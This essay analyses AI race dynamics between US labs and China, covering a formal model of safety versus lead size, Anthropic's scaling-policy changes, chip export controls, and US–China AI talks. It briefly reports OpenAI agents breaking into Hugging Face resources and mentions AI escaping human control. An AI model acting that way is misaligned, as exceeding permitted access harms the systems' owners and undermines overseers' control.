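Every leading US company has a closer competitor than China. If OpenAI is three months behind Anthropic, it can catch up while Anthropic waits 90 days, whether the best Chinese model is 7 months behind or 24. Google launched four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, and it says the last one leads an index of coding ability.

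Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that while a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. She points out that OpenAI's safety rules have said since 2025 that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

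Anthropic made the same argument about itself in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", and that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in front. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter describing "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support work on ways to slow the whole frontier at once. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

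A national lead gives companies time only if something makes them all slow down together. A law could do this, which is the main reason Amodei directs his proposals to Congress. The companies could also agree to slow down, but *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that they would need an exemption from antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. Without a law or an agreement, Anthropic would have no more time even if export controls doubled the US lead over China.

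The government may not want to use the lead to be careful either. President Trump answered the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and he has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. The May paper treats this reluctance as a result of a close race, but Trump also says that the US is ahead.

### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models mathematically how a lead affects caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI turns out safe.

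A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks another team's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Say that all teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will cut corners if the first number is larger, which happens when *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without giving the second team a reason to do so:

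*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With *e* = 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a 25% chance that the AI is safe, and a lead of 0.4 gives a 50% chance. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader takes every precaution. This supports Anthropic's claim that a developer with a larger lead can be more careful. It also suggests that the benefit grows gradually with the lead, so even a few more months are worth having.

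The Δ in the formula is the lead over the second team, whatever country it is in. For Anthropic in 2026, the second team is another US company. Δ would be the lead over China only if a law made the US companies behave like a single team.

Greater enmity makes the leader less careful. If *e* rises from 0.4 to 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead cuts its safety from 50% to 25%. This is awkward for Anthropic, which tells officials that a Chinese victory would be terrible. The more widely people in both countries believe something like that about the other side, the further ahead the leader must be before it can be careful.

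Extra capability makes the race safer if the leader gets it and more dangerous if the second team does. If the leader is 0.4 ahead, a 0.2 improvement by the second team halves the leader's safety. Distillation has this effect, and so would selling China better chips if China were in second place. An improvement that raises both teams equally changes nothing. The race is also safer when capabilities vary a lot between teams, because skill, rather than cutting corners, then usually decides who wins.

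Knowing more about capabilities can make teams less careful. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety, and the size of the lead doesn't matter. Suppose two teams' capabilities are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with *e* = 1. If the teams know neither capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both, the chance rises to about 67%, because most leads are small and a leader with a close rival takes more risks. This knowledge makes the leader more careful only when its lead is above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. By this logic, headlines about Kimi K3 erasing the US lead could have made US companies less careful even if the headlines were wrong.

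The model covers a single race in which capabilities are fixed and nobody copies anyone, so it can't predict what a waiting period would do in 2027. A newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute includes the case in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to The New Indian Express, the sprint ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and a shortage of chips doesn't end it. But the capability gap is a variable in the newer model, and chips affect that gap, so they presumably have some influence on whether the sprint is worth trying.

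### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic had already made its own caution depend on a lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more dangerous. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards fell behind. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

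This is close to what the formula in "Racing to the Precipice" predicts. The old promise set a level of safety regardless of what competitors did, and the new one lets it vary with Δ. There is a reasonable case for the change, because the world might be no safer if Anthropic paused and a less careful company took its place. But the policy now requires the least of Anthropic when the race is closest, which is when companies are likely to take the most risks, according to the May paper.

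The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will give up some time even with US rivals close behind. It did so less than two weeks after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, when a company has good reason to avoid worrying investors. Still, six weeks is a short delay, and a promise that depends on having a lead gives Anthropic a further reason to stay in front. Amodei writes that a company which is ahead can pull others towards better safety practices "with more force", but he admits that being ahead also makes the whole field move faster.

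### Objections from people who want to go further

Lifland supports most of the November proposals but thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. The US lead is much shorter than that, so he wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. That fallback is a slower version of Amodei's strategy, and it depends just as much on having a lead. The two mainly disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe, and neither can prove his answer.

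Others reject the race altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. For people who hold this view, a lead is useful only for bringing China to an agreement.

Several critics accept the aim but doubt the means. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The evaluators Anthropic volunteered to accept in September had no such backing. The November essay partly meets this objection by calling for mandatory rules and for officials who can block a model. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and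 perhaps larger than Amodei says. But he reports that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, criticizes the plan from the opposite direction. He complains that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control without saying how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that rules only rich companies can follow would protect those companies from competition. The rules would exempt smaller companies, but the June order against Anthropic's own models makes his worry about officials reasonable.

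### A lead can be spent only once

Anthropic argues that a lead would give developers time to be careful, but also that the lead would grow during that time through AI-led research, which a waiting period would slow. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction between Amodei's warnings that AI could escape human control and his wish for an overwhelming advantage in AI. The New Indian Express complains that he asks the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

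US companies can slow down and still widen their lead only if Chinese companies slow down more. Export controls might achieve this. If a chip shortage held Chinese companies to 80% of US companies' full speed, China would make 9.6 months' worth of progress in a year. US companies could then give up 2.4 months a year to safety work and keep the same lead. The lead would grow only if they gave up less than that.

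Better controls would therefore allow more caution every year, which makes the case for them stronger than the table of waits suggests. But US companies can use each of those months either for safety or for extending the lead. If the US used all of them for safety, its lead in 2028 would still be about seven months, well short of the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's good scenario.

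## Whether this is a strategy for shaping rivals

Anthropic hopes that a large lead in AI would also deter Chinese aggression and win concessions from Beijing. If so, the export controls are part of a lead-based strategy, which seeks an advantage in AI in order to change what rivals do or can do. A company that wants to be ahead only because market leaders earn more does not have such a strategy.

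### Four ways a lead can affect a rival

- **Denial:** the rival can't build powerful AI. A Chinese company without enough chips can't train a frontier model, whatever its government wants.
- **Deterrence:** the rival is able to attack but doesn't dare, because it expects to lose.
- **Bargaining:** the leader offers the rival something, such as chips or access to models, in return for a change in its conduct.
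- **Rule-setting:** the leader and its partners agree on safety standards and terms of trade, and the rival has to adapt if it wants to do business with them.

Denial works even if the Chinese government refuses all talks. The other three depend on what that government chooses, and therefore on what it believes, for instance about whether the US government keeps its promises.

None of these requires a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough for complete world domination. A country with such a lead wouldn't have to bargain, because nobody could refuse its demands. Anthropic used the phrase without defining it in its April 2025 comment on the Diffusion Rule, but it has not claimed that the US could or should dominate the world. Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen comes closest to Bostrom's meaning,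 but the rival in that comparison is further behind than Anthropic expects China to fall.

### What Anthropic's texts propose

All four ways appear in the first text, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed an "entente strategy" in October 2024, three months before his essay on DeepSeek. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot would be a share in the benefits of powerful AI for any country that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.

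Amodei expected more and more countries to accept the offer, until the remaining adversaries were so isolated that they would do better to accept it too. They would have to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the US shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s onwards on condition that recipients didn't use it for weapons. That precedent is mixed. Many countries got reactors and never built a bomb, but India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water.

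The January 2025 essay is almost entirely about denial, and Amodei offers Beijing no bargain. He does suggest why a US lead would affect China's conduct, writing that its government has behaved aggressively abroad and would be "far more unfettered" if it could match the US in AI. This is a kind of deterrence, though he doesn't develop the idea.

In 2024, Amodei treated the benefits of AI as a reward for countries that joined the coalition's side. In the footnote to the 2025 essay, he also wants China to have them, along with everyone else. Both positions can't be policy at once, because the coalition can't bargain with benefits that China will get anyway. He may have wanted to sound less threatening, or he may have changed his mind.

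Anthropic's May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028 returns to the other three ways. Anthropic writes that if the US acts quickly, it may be possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the good scenario, this lead deters aggression, lets democracies set the rules for AI, and gives Washington "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on "AI governance, strategic competition, and trade". Anthropic also calls a lead a prerequisite for getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states.

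Trade is a surprising item on that list. A country could reasonably ask for help with AI safety on the grounds that an accident would harm everyone, but better terms of trade mostly benefit the country that gets them. A Chinese official who read the paper could conclude that the US would use its lead to get whatever it wanted.

Amodei returned to the coalition in "Policy on the AI Exponential" in June 2026. He wanted to make it "more and more attractive" to belong to and "less and less attractive" to stay outside. Members would defend one another, share chips, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit "less naturally aligned" countries that met its standards. Ideally, he wrote, the whole world would join.

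All four texts call for export controls, and in each of them democracies hold the lead. The terms offered to adversaries have changed more. In 2024 adversaries had to stop competing to get a deal. By June 2026 they could in principle join the coalition and share the chips if they accepted its rules. That is a better offer, although Amodei still wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" governments that remain committed to repression.

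### Five tests

Five questions help to decide whether each text describes a strategy for shaping rivals.

| Question | October 2024 | January 2025 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lead a means to something else? | Yes, to set the terms for powerful AI | Yes, to prevent Chinese military dominance | Yes, to get "favorable terms" and time for rules | Yes, to build a coalition and contain repressive governments |
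| Is a rival's conduct a stated target? | Yes, it should stop competing | Barely; the target is what China can build | Yes, on AI governance, competition and trade | Yes, on safety and repression |
| Who would hold the lead? | A coalition of democracies | The US and its allies | The US and its allies, with all the leading companies in the US | A coalition of sovereign states |
| Are there terms on which the pressure would end? | Yes, but vague | No | No | Yes, joining the coalition |
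| Is permanence sought? | Hoped for | Called a possibility | Unclear | No, if everyone joins |

The answers to the last question have varied the most. In 2024 Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they gained when the Soviet Union collapsed. In the May 2026 paper, Anthropic says it supports a "near-term lead", but in its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. The paper also rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". This view is realistic about rivalry between great powers, but it also means no event would mark when the US could relax the controls.

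Critics who don't accept that democracies are the good side care about who holds the power. The left-wing American magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and objects that he is handing more power to the world's most lethal military. To answer such critics, he has to rely on the domestic safeguards he proposes, which the US has not adopted.

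### If Beijing accepted every safety demand

None of the four texts says that the US should lift its export controls if Beijing agrees to everything safety researchers ask and Chinese companies comply. That could mean the companies test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, admit foreign inspectors, report accidents within a day and stop publishing the parameters of models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

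The logic of the January 2025 essay implies that the export controls should stay even if Chinese models are safe. The essay wants the controls to prevent Chinese military dominance, and a model that passes every safety test can still coordinate a swarm of drones. Safety research might even make Chinese AI more useful to the army, since commanders want systems that reliably do what they intend.

The May paper contains no promise either. Much of it concerns censorship and surveillance, which Chinese companies could continue even under a perfect safety agreement. The June essay comes closest to an answer, because members of its coalition would share chips freely. But each member would need safeguards similar to those Amodei proposes for the US, such as a court's power to switch off autonomous weapons. China's courts and army answer to the Communist Party, so joining would require the Party to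 accept limits on its power that it has always refused.

This is a defensible position for someone whose main fear is AI-powered tyranny, but it means that China can't earn relief from the controls by cooperating on safety. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to come with a believable assurance that the other side will avoid the punishment if it complies. If Beijing expects to face the same controls whatever it does about safety, the controls give it no reason to do more.

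Amodei's other writing makes an assurance harder to believe. According to The Decoder, he advocated in January 2026 using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". In his 2024 essay, he describes how this might work, citing Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia and has written about how protesters can break a dictator's hold on people. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI that has superhuman versions of Popović's skills and that no dictator could block. He thinks democracies probably wouldn't need to spread propaganda, only to let information flow freely.

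Many people in democracies, and some in China, would welcome this. But it goes beyond all four ways of influencing a rival government, because it aims to help citizens replace that government. The Party is unlikely to give up competing in AI in return for benefits from a coalition that also hopes to weaken the Party's hold on power. A serious offer would probably have to include a promise not to use AI this way, which Amodei would presumably find hard to make.

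### The case for and against the label

Considerable evidence supports calling this a strategy for shaping rivals. Three of the four texts describe what other governments should do and how a lead would help bring that about. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he hoped the US would use its lead to set up international governance of AI. Critics read him the same way. *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need*, in the newsletter Nonzero, summarises the 2024 plan as a refusal to share superior AI with autocracies until they stop competing. It calls the plan "completely bonkers", though it accepts that his worry about authoritarianism is sincere. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, a forum version of his 2024 reply to Amodei, Tegmark reports that other supporters of the strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

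The best evidence against calling this a strategy for shaping rivals is what Anthropic has asked the US government to do. All its requests concerning chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power aim to deny China access, and none comes with conditions that China could meet. Under the permanent ban in the draft AI OVERWATCH Act, a president who wanted to trade chips for safety commitments would first need Congress to change the law.

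Supporters of the bill reply that without it, a president could trade the chips for something much less important, such as bigger Chinese purchases of soybeans. Washington's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales had nothing to do with AI safety. Limiting the president's discretion protects the lead, which Anthropic considers the source of all the leverage. But a permanent ban also makes that leverage harder to use, because a president can't offer the chips in negotiations.

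The label "strategy for shaping rivals" fits the essays of 2024 and June 2026 well and the January 2025 essay badly. It fits the May 2026 paper fairly well, because the paper names concessions but no terms for ending the pressure. Anthropic's requests to Congress would carry out only the denial part of the strategy, and someone else would have to do the bargaining.

### When leverage would work

Anthropic claims that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead. Jeffrey Ding thinks chip export controls undermine cooperation. A simple calculation shows how both could be right.

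Say that Beijing values parity with the US at *V* and the terms on offer at *B*. It thinks it has a chance *p* of reaching parity if it refuses the terms, and a chance *q* that Washington will honour them if it accepts. Ignoring everything else, Beijing should accept if

*q* × *B* > *p* × *V*

Let *V* be 100 and *B* be 40. If Beijing fully trusts Washington (*q* = 1) and thinks it has a 30% chance of catching up (*p* = 0.3), accepting is worth 40 and competing is worth 30, so it accepts. If it thinks its chance is 50%, competing is worth 50 and it refuses. A larger US lead makes *p* smaller, which supports Anthropic's case. But if the controls reduce Beijing's trust from 100% to 70%, accepting is worth only 28, and Beijing refuses even if its chance of catching up is only 30%, which supports Ding's.

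A bigger lead can also make *B* smaller, because a country that is far ahead may see no need to offer much. The Cold War provides one example of this problem and one of leverage that worked.

In 1946 the US, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The US would have given up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the US to disarm first, refused the plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. The US monopoly didn't produce a deal, perhaps because Moscow was confident it could catch up.

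NATO's decision in 1979 to station new missiles in Europe is more encouraging for Anthropic. NATO offered to negotiate over them, and from 1981 the US said it would cancel them if the Soviet Union dismantled its own missiles of that type. Moscow refused at first and NATO deployed them in 1983, but in 1987 the two sides agreed to destroy all their missiles of that type. Many other things had changed by then, including the Soviet leader. But Moscow knew exactly what it had to do to get rid of the American missiles, whereas Beijing has no comparable offer on chips.

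### The 2026 dialogue

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in September on a new dialogue, which would meet by November. The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "superintelligence". The US lead in AI was then about six or seven months, much less than Anthropic recommends for such talks.

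The most concrete part of the agreement is a channel for the US and China to warn each other about serious AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a technology consultant specialising in China, as saying a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face in July. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

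US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that he thought future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups.

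A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said in the interview that the US would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. The agreement on military decisions would matter a great deal if both armies followed it, but the public accounts mention no way of checking.

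These results are weak evidence for Anthropic's claim. The talks show that a large lead isn't necessary to start talking, at least on subjects where both countries benefit. Neither side needs leverage to want a warning about a runaway program. Chris McGuire thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the present relationship allows. He says that the US is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes talks about cooperation harder. In the calculation above, his view implies that *p* is still high. He may be right, but nobody has tried the talks with a two-year lead.

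### How Beijing responded to the controls

The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting and offers a small test of Ding's claim. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Beijing did not abandon the dialogue over the new controls, although they may have made it less willing to agree to anything difficult.

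Beijing also did not visibly offer concessions on safety to get the controls lifted. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese summary of the meeting mentioned chips. The leaders may have discussed them privately, but there is no public sign that they linked chip controls to safety.

China has also responded with its own leverage. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that a Chinese ban on selling the critical minerals gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was suspended only until late November. Gallium and germanium go into some chips. China could also bring back its limits on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told the newspaper that restricting rare earths would wreck the trade truce, so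 Beijing should hold off and negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

Garcia Herrero's advice suggests an easier way for China to get relief than changing its AI policy. Trump said in November that the US could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. His reported remarks included no conditions about safety or repression. If China expects to get the chips by waiting and keeping on good terms with the president, it has little reason to make the kind of concessions Anthropic wants.

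Setting the rules has gone no better. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the summit while Xi asked for coordination. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, which would give Amodei's coalition of democracies no special authority. A country that is behind naturally wants common rules, and Xi's request may be partly tactical. But although Anthropic can help build the US lead, only Washington can decide how to use it, and a government that doesn't want international rules won't use its lead to write them, however large the lead becomes.

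### Chip controls for a different purpose

Someone can support the same chip controls without wanting a US lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. In a 2025 comment on US policy, it supported chip controls as groundwork for a coordinated halt to AI development.

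Countries that agreed to stop training more powerful models would need a way to check that nobody was cheating. Training takes thousands of chips, which are much easier to count than algorithms or researchers, but only if governments know where the chips are. Export licences, action against smuggling and location checks on chips would all help governments track them. A halt would also be harder to enforce if advanced chips were already scattered among unknown buyers.

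MIRI's purpose would lead to different choices later on. Inspectors would have to count chips in the US as well as in China, and Anthropic would have to stop training more powerful models along with everyone else. The US would need China's agreement, so it would have to offer terms that Beijing could accept without changing China's political system. A rule that keeps a million chips out of China serves Anthropic's purpose even if those chips go to US companies and speed up their research, but it serves MIRI's purpose only if it makes an agreement to stop more likely.
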